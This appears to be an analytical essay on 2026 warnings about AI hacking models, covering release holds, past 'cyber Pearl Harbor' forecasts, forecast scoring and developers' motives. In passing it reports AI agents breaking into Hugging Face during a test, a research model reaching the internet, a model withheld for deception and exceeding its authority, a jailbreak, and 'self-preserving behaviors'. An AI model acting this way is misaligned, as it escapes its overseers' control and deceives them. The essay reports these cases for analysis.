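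OpenAI said in its November statement that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Besides safety reviews before staff use and before release, it requires a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. This process can stop the release of a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults no cyber threshold covers, but OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol that month, though it rated both Critical.

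### Moonshot removes the attack material

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. It planned to publish the weights, so it could not rely on filters or account checks. According to TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%.

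Moonshot's precaution prevented about a sixth of the increase in the score, which rose by 48 percentage points from one model to the next and would have risen by 57.5 without it. Much of what a model needs for hacking is ordinary skill at programming and at working through long problems, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at other tasks.

Removing the material has one advantage over training a model to refuse. Users with the weights can undo refusal training, but if the model never learned the material, they have to supply it themselves. A criminal gang with a collection of published exploits could still do that, and Moonshot has no way to stop it. The weights became public on 4 November, and a month later the model led an index of open-weight models, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

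A single score can't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to OpenAI's Critical level, because many hacking tests use planted flaws or weak targets. If a better test later showed that the model could exploit many hardened systems, it would be too late for Moonshot to restrict it.

### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Fable 5.2 had gone on sale three weeks earlier with an older set of filters.

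Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had separately delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait two weeks before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The training delay may have little effect on the danger. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

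Anthropic no longer had a general commitment to pause. It had promised to stop training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February, as Axios noted in its report on Astra. Anthropic argued at the time that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Amodei answered in November that a pause could set an example for other companies. Johnson reported that Amodei also wanted the government to have the power to require such pauses, which would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing first.

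### How much the thresholds changed

In 2026, developers made eight main decisions to hold something back. OpenAI based two of them on a cyber threshold, and developers gave other reasons for the remaining six.

| When | What the developer held back | Reason it gave | Did it cite a cyber threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic: general release of Mythos Preview | Skill at hacking | No |
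| After the July breach | OpenAI: some training, for two weeks | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No |
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra without stricter controls | Could not rule out Critical | Yes |
| 1 September | OpenAI: Astra's advanced cyber functions | Astra was Critical | Yes |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training and testing of its strongest models, for 11 days | A research model reached the internet | No |
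| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its authority | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Misuse filters not good enough | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic: training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Security and alignment | No |

The threshold gave OpenAI a reason to warn the public about Astra almost four weeks before release, and the company spent that time on controls it might otherwise have added more slowly. It also led OpenAI to give fewer people the model's full abilities. OpenAI might have taken many of the same steps anyway after the Hugging Face breach, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused.

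In practice, a Critical rating has meant stronger safeguards and restricted access to the most dangerous functions, rather than withholding the whole model. By the end of November, OpenAI had released every model it had publicly rated Critical. The longer interruptions followed accidents or doubts about safeguards, which a developer can't foresee when it writes a threshold. But a developer that holds a model back voluntarily can release it whenever it chooses, so Anthropic could end its November pause without showing anyone outside the company that its filters had improved.

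## How have warnings of this kind fared?

Developers held models back in 2026 partly because they feared attacks that had not yet happened. American officials and writers have predicted catastrophic cyberattacks since the early 1990s, long before any AI model could hack, so we can compare the warnings about Mythos with those earlier predictions.

### Thirty years of "cyber Pearl Harbor"

The best-known older warning came from Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech to business leaders in New York, Panetta (2012) said that attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said that several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor".

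Panetta's main evidence was Shamoon, a program that had wiped more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company two months earlier. The attack was very destructive for one company, but it hit office computers and oil production continued. Panetta also said that intruders had got into the control systems of American infrastructure, but he gave no details that an outsider could check. He renewed his warning in 2019, according to C4ISRNET (2019), a news site on military technology. In February 2026 he warned again, this time about adversaries with AI.

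Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, who study public argument, traced such warnings from 1991 to 2016 in *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019). They found that the warnings came mainly from government officials and that news media repeated them uncritically. The warnings often lacked evidence and did not make clear who would attack.

In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) called warnings of this kind threat inflation, meaning attempts by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. They compared the warnings to claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, when newspapers printed what anonymous officials told them and officials then cited the newspapers. They also checked two blackouts that *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, had linked to malicious software or hackers. Official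 investigators had found that no malicious software contributed to the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, and three inquiries had attributed the 2007 blackout in Brazil to soot and dust on power line insulators.

Brito and Watkins did accept one piece of evidence, Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010. It had damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and anyone could examine its code. By that standard, the evidence about Mythos is mixed. The claim about a Fortune 100 company rests on unnamed sources, as did the stories that Brito and Watkins criticised. The old flaw in OpenBSD is more like Stuxnet, because outsiders can study the faulty code and the patch. But Stuxnet did real damage, and nobody has shown Mythos doing damage on anything like the scale of the warnings.

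In an earlier paper, *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), Lawson supposed that an attack on infrastructure had succeeded and asked whether society would then collapse. He looked at comparable disasters, including wartime bombing. A day after the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima, survivors had partly restored power in some areas, and the city's twelve banks had begun making payments from a single branch. The 2003 blackout affected 50 million people for two days, and in New York residents directed traffic. These cases are good evidence against predictions of panic and social collapse but weaker evidence against financial thresholds, because the blackout cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, well above California's $1 billion threshold if lost business counts.

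James Lewis wrote in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020) that people had been predicting a catastrophic cyberattack for 25 years and none had occurred. Lewis counted only attacks that caused mass casualties and destruction, a stricter test than California's. His statement that no one had ever died from a cyberattack now looks wrong, given later research on ransomware in hospitals. But his explanation for why no catastrophe had occurred is useful. He argued that criminals and terrorists lacked the skill to cause one, while the few states that had the skill feared retaliation. Models such as Mythos and Astra weaken the argument about skill but don't change the fear of retaliation.

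The long period without a catastrophic attack is also weaker evidence against small risks than against large ones. If the chance of such an attack had been 10% every year, there would have been about a 4% chance of thirty years without one. If it had been 3%, there would have been a 40% chance. So the record is strong evidence against claims that catastrophe was imminent, but it can't distinguish a yearly risk of 3% from no risk at all, and a 3% risk would justify a good deal of precaution.

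Many of the warnings were also about what someone could do. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Admiral Michael Rogers, the director of the National Security Agency, testified in 2014 that China and a few other countries could probably shut down the American power grid. None of them has done so, but Rogers may still have been right that they could. The Axios sentence about Mythos is the same kind of claim.

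### GPT-2, the model people compare with Mythos

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first held it back. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model since then that a major developer refused to release as too dangerous, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned of misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI first released a much smaller version of its model, then larger ones in stages so that people could study the effects of each. The announcement does not contain the words "too dangerous to release", though people often attribute them to it. OpenAI called the decision to hold back the full model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that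 some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. By the time it released a half-size version, OpenAI knew of five groups that had reproduced the model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a DeepLearning.AI news item.

Nine months after the announcement, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, including its weights. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason for the release.

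The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI at the time for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. That criticism has held up well for GPT-2, since anyone could download the full model from November 2019 and no wave of fake news or phishing was traced to it. The danger OpenAI named was real, as later models did write convincing phishing messages, but GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm.

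Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, sees the same routine in the GPT-2 and Mythos warnings: "Scare, hype, release." He wrote this in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* in June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. He pointed out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both now at Anthropic, had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, and that the world had not ended in the two months since the panic over Mythos. He mentioned that Anthropic had added guardrails, but not that they held back the hacking ability it had warned about.

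The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* noted that there is also much more evidence this time. In 2019 OpenAI could show that GPT-2 wrote fluent text. In 2026 Anthropic could show working exploits, and OpenAI's experts later watched Astra break into a browser. The GPT-2 case is therefore a fair reason to doubt forecasts of damage, but not a good reason to doubt that the newer models can hack.

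### The Y2K problem

When people take precautions and no disaster follows, the precautions may have worked or the danger may have been small. The standard example is Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent perhaps $500 billion worldwide to check and replace systems, and very little went wrong.

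In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. He compared countries that had prepared thoroughly, such as Australia, with those that had not, such as Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Italy had no more trouble than Australia. Many small businesses that had done nothing opened as usual in January 2000. The warnings could also be tested early, because the consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as many organisations entered their 2000 financial year. That implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin thought the best forecast for 2000 was also zero.

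Others argue that the repairs worked. The Conversation argues that people who prepared also protected those who didn't, because suppliers sent software patches around the world. Some failures may also have gone unreported. Senator Bob Bennett, who led the Senate's committee on the problem, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their failures, according to Deseret News.

Quiggin responded to the point about shared patches by noting that experts had insisted every organisation must check its own devices one by one, which a patch written in America could not have done for an Italian factory. If shared patches were enough, he argued, Australia could have copied Italy and saved most of what it spent. Both sides may be partly right. Repairs to widely used software probably prevented some failures, while much of the device-by-device checking probably prevented very few.

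Quiggin's comparison with people who did not prepare is useful, but it is harder to apply to Mythos. Italy faced the year 2000 date change whether or not it was ready, while a software project that never patched its flaws in 2026 was in danger only if an attacker could find and exploit them. Anthropic's restrictions kept its model away from most attackers, so unpatched projects were not fully tested.

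A quiet period after a restricted release is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in April someone thought the danger equally likely to be real or exaggerated. Suppose also that, if it was real, the chance of a disaster by December was 70% with an open release and 10% with a restricted one, and that if it was exaggerated, the chance was 1% either way. Eight months without a disaster would lower the person's belief that the danger was real from 50% to 23% after an open release, but only to 48% after a restricted one.

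### Scoring the warnings of 2026

Few of the warnings about AI and hacking specified both an event and a date, so most cannot be scored as forecasts.

In March, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, one source briefed on the coming models told Axios that a large-scale attack "could hit this year". Anthropic privately warned officials that such attacks were much more likely in 2026, which is more definite but no easier to check. If the yearly chance rose from 2% to 10%, the warning was correct, but a year without an attack was still nine times as likely as a year with one. In a draft blog post obtained by Fortune, Anthropic also predicted a wave of models able to exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". The wave has arrived, since OpenAI alone had rated three models Critical by November. AI has also found flaws much faster than open-source maintainers have patched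 them, but the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited stayed flat.

The April claim about a Fortune 100 company described what a model could do and gave no date for an attack. By early December, no Fortune 100 company had publicly blamed an AI-assisted attack for bringing it down.

Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, made a more precise prediction. He told Platformer in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months", which meant early October. Then, he said, every ransomware gang would be able to find bugs and turn them into weapons at minimal cost, without leaving traces for the police. His prediction about open models looks roughly right. AISLE's tool had small open models find the FreeBSD flaw without telling them where to look, and Moonshot published the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. But neither is a direct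 comparison of open models with Mythos at searching whole programs, and the leading models had improved by then.

The part of the warning about ransomware gangs has not visibly come true. Tests of Kimi K3 in the summer showed that open models lagged most at turning a bug into a working exploit. If Stamos is right that gangs would leave no traces of using such models, investigators could miss for a while that gangs had started using them, though they would still notice a large rise in victims.

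*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) had the most official backing. The heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, wrote on 22 June that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." Their forecast about capabilities proved right when OpenAI rated Astra Critical ten weeks later. They made no prediction about damage except that breaches would occur, as they do every year. Their advice to patch faster, replace unsupported systems and rehearse for incidents was sound whether or not their forecast came true, and they acknowledged that none of it was new.

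One of the clearest forecasts of the year, the AI Security Institute's about its Zero Energy network, erred in the other direction.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | What had happened by early December | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed source, March | A large-scale attack could come in 2026 | End of 2026 | No clear case | Too vague: "could", and no stated size |
| Anthropic, March | Mythos makes such attacks much more likely in 2026 | End of 2026 | No clear case | Too vague: no probability |
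| Anthropic's leaked draft, March | A wave of models that outpace defenders | None | Strong models arrived; the share of flaws exploited stayed flat | Half right |
| Axios, April | Mythos could bring down a Fortune 100 company | None | No known case | Can't be scored as a forecast |
| Axios, April | Full release could unleash catastrophe | None | No full release | Untested |
| Stamos, April | Open models catch up at finding bugs | Early October | Large gains, but no direct comparison | Roughly right |
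| Stamos, April | Every ransomware gang can then make cheap weapons from bugs | Early October | No visible sign | Not borne out so far |
| Anthropic, June | Many other companies have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 | OpenAI has them | Still open |
| Five Eyes agencies, June | AI transforms hacking within months | Months | Astra rated Critical in September | Right about ability; names no attack |
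| AI Security Institute | No model released in 2026 solves Zero Energy | End of 2026 | Two did | Wrong: too low |

The forecasts about ability did well, and where they missed they were sometimes too cautious. Those about damage were mostly too vague to fail.

### Two events that look like fulfilment

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple are all in the Fortune 100, so a reader who remembered the Axios column might have thought the attack had happened.

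Government officials and the companies told the Associated Press that they had no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. Such early statements can turn out to be wrong, but the blackouts in *Cyber War* are a good reason not to assume an attack when investigators have found none.

AI did play an indirect part. Organisations were hurrying to patch the many flaws that models had found, and a hurried patch can break the system it is meant to protect. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. Such an outage resembles the CrowdStrike accident of 2024 more than an attack, and it means that rushing to prevent a disaster can also do harm.

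The Binance theft in late October was a crime, and the roughly $6.3 billion stolen was far above California's $1 billion threshold. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance, after its own investigation, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

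How much AI mattered is disputed. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the AI tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Earlier thefts support this view. In February 2025, more than a year before Mythos existed, the FBI blamed the same North Korean group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. The Binance theft is therefore weak evidence for the warnings about Mythos, which were about attackers using a model to find and exploit flaws. The theft would probably not meet California's definition either, because people seem to have directed it throughout.

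In both cases the trouble differed from what the warnings described. So did the July breach of Hugging Face, where the intruders were OpenAI's own agents taking a test. Similarly, American officials had spent years preparing for attacks on power stations when Russia instead interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Lawson and Middleton argued in C4ISRNET that constant worry about doomsday had made the actual threat harder to see. A company that prepared only for a criminal with Mythos would likewise have missed the risks from its own AI tools and hurried patches.

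### The prediction that nobody tested

VandeHei and Allen's most serious prediction was that Mythos could cause a catastrophe if it were fully released. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave the public its models' strongest hacking abilities, so the absence of a catastrophe can't show that the prediction was wrong or that the restrictions prevented one.

Two cases have partly tested these warnings. The forum users who got into Mythos Preview reportedly did not attack anyone, but they were trying to avoid notice. Kimi K3 has been free to download since late July without effective safeguards, and no known catastrophe has followed. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts about open release, though Kimi K3 was much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

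Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test, but its weights had been public for only a month by early December. Serious attackers often prepare for longer than that. The Binance thieves took months, as did the attackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015. If an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits circulates for a year or two without a catastrophic attack, that will be much stronger evidence that the warnings were exaggerated than the lack of such an attack in 2026.

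## Do those who warn, or those who dismiss the warnings, have something to gain?

Since nobody has tested what a full release of Mythos would do, much of the argument has been about motives. Critics accuse Anthropic of promoting fear for its own gain, and officials and security firms that repeat the warnings face similar accusations. Many of the critics also have money or influence at stake.

### What Anthropic could gain

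Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic on a podcast of "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then announces "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The $100 million was actually the value of the free usage Anthropic had offered its partners and open-source developers, though it planned to charge them once that ran out.

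Publicity was valuable to Anthropic because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In April, Axios put the company's possible value at nearly $800 billion. The sale in November raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The prospectus would have been the obvious place to stress the danger if Anthropic had expected fear to attract investors. Anthropic did warn there that its models could show "self-preserving behaviors", but American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks.

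Fear might still attract customers. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September. The Axios column said Mythos could bring down companies of this kind, and a frightened company may well pay for the same model to defend itself. However, the figure does not separate spending on security from spending on Anthropic's coding tools, which had driven its growth before anyone outside the company had heard of Mythos.

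Restricting a model also makes it harder for rivals to copy by distillation. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, Anthropic switched users whose requests looked like distillation to a weaker model without telling them, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Anthropic may have restricted Mythos Preview in April partly for fear of copying, but it still sold a model of the same class to the public nine weeks later.

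### Regulatory capture

The charge that Anthropic uses fear to get favourable rules is older than Mythos. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company instead of the public. Sacks's theory is that Anthropic wants rules that it can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

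Dario Amodei replied at more length in August 2026, after Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models.

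Those exemptions answer the charge for ordinary start-ups. They are a weaker answer in the case of a company that publishes the weights of a very strong model, because a strict rule about safeguards could keep that company out of the market while Anthropic kept selling. Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models, so whether the charge holds depends on what Anthropic's proposals would require of those models.

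### How much did the restriction cost?

Anthropic did not give up all the revenue from Mythos Preview, which weakens an argument its defenders can make, that a company interested only in money would have sold its best model to everyone. Its launch announcement set a price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written for partners who had used up their free credits. That is about three times the price of the model's successor, which costs $8 and $40 according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Even if the partners used all $100 million of free credits, the credits were worth little more than a day's revenue for a company taking in $30 billion a year, and providing them cost Anthropic less than their face value. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations.

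Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to offer Mythos to everyone anyway. In April, Axios reported that demand was already straining Anthropic's capacity and causing outages. Tangermann reports in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic* that when Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, the White House objected on security grounds, and one source worried that the government would be left with too little computing power. Anthropic denied that this was a problem. But if capacity was short, a general release of Mythos would have displaced some sales of other Claude models.

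The revenue Anthropic lost by not making a general release in April was too small to rule out a commercial motive. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a release would have raised revenue by 10% for the nine weeks until Fable 5 went on sale. The loss would then be about $0.5 billion. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, so if the publicity raised that value by only 0.1%, its owners gained nearly $1 billion. Nobody knows whether the publicity had that effect.

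The warnings may have hurt Anthropic more in June. Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable 5, which led to the export controls that cut off Anthropic's customers. This fits poorly with the theory of regulatory capture, because the government restricted the same company that had frightened it. Anthropic also changed its tone when its own product was at stake. According to Lawfare, it argued that many openly available models had the same weakness.

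Anthropic also points to its openness. It gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to the model, reported flaws to software makers before publishing them, and promised a public progress report within 90 days, then delivered it in 45. It also privately warned American officials at least a month before the launch, according to Fortune (2026). All of this could improve a company's image, but letting outsiders test the model was a risk, because they might have found it weaker than Anthropic claimed.

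Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complained that Anthropic had given no false-alarm rate and no comparison with existing security tools. She said withholding the model served the company's "safety first" image while making its claims harder to check. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a joint essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, called the published examples a "highlight reel" for the same reason, but also described holding the model back as "evidence of seriousness". Anthropic later answered part of the complaint by publishing the share of findings that outside reviewers had judged real.

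### Officials and security firms

Brito and Watkins warned in 2011 that government agencies and their contractors could profit from exaggerated cyber threats, much as the defence industry had profited from the Cold War. Any officials who hoped Mythos would bring bigger budgets have seen little sign of them at CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency. It has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million, according to the Brennan Center. The officials in the Axios column gained no personal attention either, because the columnists did not name them.

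Authority is a more plausible gain. After Mythos, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, called for developers to prove that models are safe before release, as drug companies must with new medicines. thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* quotes a critic from the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, as saying that such power would be "ripe for abuse no matter the administration". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* raises a similar worry, that officials might block models whose answers they consider "woke".

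However, many of these officials belonged to an administration that had dismissed AI safety concerns a year earlier. Reversing a public position is usually embarrassing, so their change of mind counts for more than a warning from someone who had always wanted regulation. It counts for somewhat less because they learned about the model partly from Anthropic.

Security firms have a simpler interest, since frightened customers buy more protection. Peter Swire, a professor of cyber security at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that security vendors and companies' own security chiefs have "a rational incentive" to stress the worst consequences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, added that organisations rarely lose money "by predicting calamity". Palo Alto Networks, a security company and one of Anthropic's launch partners, called the project a "game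 changer", according to The Hill.

Security firms can also profit by playing Mythos down. Isaac Evans, who said the response to Mythos went beyond the evidence, runs Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code. AISLE, whose small models found some of the same flaws, sells its own system. In Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at Halcyon, said that most threats still do not rely on AI at all. That may well be true, but it also suits Halcyon, which sells protection against ordinary ransomware.

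### What the sceptics could gain

Altman had a reason to belittle Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI was preparing its own share sale and courting developers who were unhappy with Anthropic. In a memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer had accused Anthropic of overstating its revenue by billions. OpenAI had also just withheld one of its own models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public.

Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, and investors in young AI companies generally benefit from light regulation. Gavin Baker, the investor who joined his attack in August, said publicly that he worried fear of AI was feeding opposition to data centres and making business harder. Baker also said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world, a claim an Anthropic spokeswoman called "complete and utter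 nonsense". Perry Metzger, who complained in April that the hype had "spread like wildfire", chairs Alliance for the Future, a group that campaigns against restrictive AI rules (Small (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’*).

Academic critics usually have less money at stake, though they also have reputations and readers to keep. Their arguments can be checked without considering these motives. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, called a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on one security benchmark "solid incremental progress". It would be equally accurate, and sound more impressive, to say that the model failed about half as often as its predecessor. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that only seven of the system card's nearly 250 pages dealt with security. That is weak evidence of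 a marketing trick, because Anthropic had put the technical details in a separate post.

Swire and Martin have no obvious stake in whether Anthropic succeeds. Martin called Mythos "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world, and Swire expected the harm to be far below the worst case.

### OpenAI reaches the same conclusion about its own model

Less than four months after Altman's remarks, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, and it later limited the model's most advanced hacking functions to selected defenders. OpenAI had mocked Anthropic for warning about a model and restricting it, but then did much the same. It still put the rest of Astra on general sale, in line with Altman's preference for broad access.

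One explanation is that Altman was wrong in April and the danger was real. Another is that OpenAI saw how much attention Anthropic had received and wanted some too. The desire for attention is less likely to fully explain the rating, because OpenAI's own rules called for a halt at the Critical level, and the rating brought stricter controls and a later release. A company that only wanted publicity could have boasted about Astra's skill and rated it only High.

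The rating is evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the whole subject to sell its products. It does not confirm what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview, because it came from another company with something to gain and concerned a newer, stronger model.

### What a motive can and cannot prove

A warning is less informative when the person giving it has something to gain, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows by how much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is as dangerous as its developer might claim, and that the developer would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings bring publicity. In 100 such cases, the danger would be real in 30, and the developer would warn in 27 of them. It would also warn in 42 of the other 70. Of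 the 69 warnings, 27 would be correct, so a warning should raise the reader's belief only from 30% to 39%.

An independent tester has less reason to raise a false alarm. If a test reports a danger 80% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not, a positive result alone raises the probability that the danger is real from 30% to 77%.

| What the reader learns | How likely if the danger is real | How likely if it is not | Belief afterwards, starting from 30% |
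|---|---|---|---|
| The developer warns | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| The developer says nothing | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| A rival dismisses the danger | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| A rival confirms the danger | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| An independent test finds the danger | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| The developer warns, then the test finds the danger | – | – | 84% |

With these numbers, a developer's warning and a rival's dismissal cancel out and leave the reader's belief at 30%. A rival's confirmation changes that belief so much because people are more informative when they speak against their own interest.

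The developer's motive affects the 60%. If warnings were so profitable that the developer issued them 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, a warning would leave the belief at 30%. Showing that Anthropic profits from fear can therefore make its warnings useless as evidence, but it can't show that the model is safe. Semafor judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", which may be right, but sincere people can still overestimate a danger.

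Repeated warnings may not be independent evidence. Suppose ten officials attended the same briefing. If a reader treated them as ten independent witnesses, each as reliable as the developer, the belief would jump from 30% to 96%. If all ten are only repeating what Anthropic told them, it should stay at 39%, the level justified by Anthropic's word alone.

The AI Security Institute does not sell models, but it is not fully independent of the companies that do. thezvi pointed out that developers let it test their models voluntarily, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Its tests are also much stronger evidence that Mythos can build exploits than that it could bring down a large company.

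### Signs of a credible warning

A specific claim is easier to trust because its author can be proved wrong. Anthropic's account of the OpenBSD flaw is specific, but "crippling swaths of the internet" is not. Sceptics can be vague too. Sacks wrote that Anthropic would have "a serious credibility problem" if threats from Mythos did not materialise, but he gave no date and did not say what would count as a threat.

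A warning is also more credible when the speaker bears a cost that is large compared with what they might gain. Free credits worth a day's revenue are weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's November pause in releasing new frontier models could cost far more, especially if it lasts. Amodei announced the pause 11 days after the company's shares began trading, so it can't have been publicity for the share sale, though a cynic could reply that Anthropic waited until it had the money.

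The best sign that a claim is true is agreement from people who gain nothing by it, or who stand to lose. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had good commercial reasons to keep quiet about the jailbreak in Fable 5. The volunteers who maintain open-source software earn nothing from either fear or reassurance, and they see each reported flaw for themselves. Their fixes confirm that Mythos found real flaws, though the curl project's experience is a reason to doubt the totals. No one in a comparable position has publicly confirmed that Mythos could bring down a Fortune 100 company.

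## Who should decide that the threshold has been crossed?

The company that wants to sell the model currently decides whether it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran most of the tests on GPT-6 Astra, judged that the model had crossed the threshold and chose the safeguards for its release. In November, OpenAI made the same judgement about GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in the system card that Zvi quotes. None of these ratings made the models easier to sell. But a rating that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and outsiders might not learn of the mistake until somebody misused the model.

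### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, reads it and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper tests. The group also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers the risk that remains after the planned protections, and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

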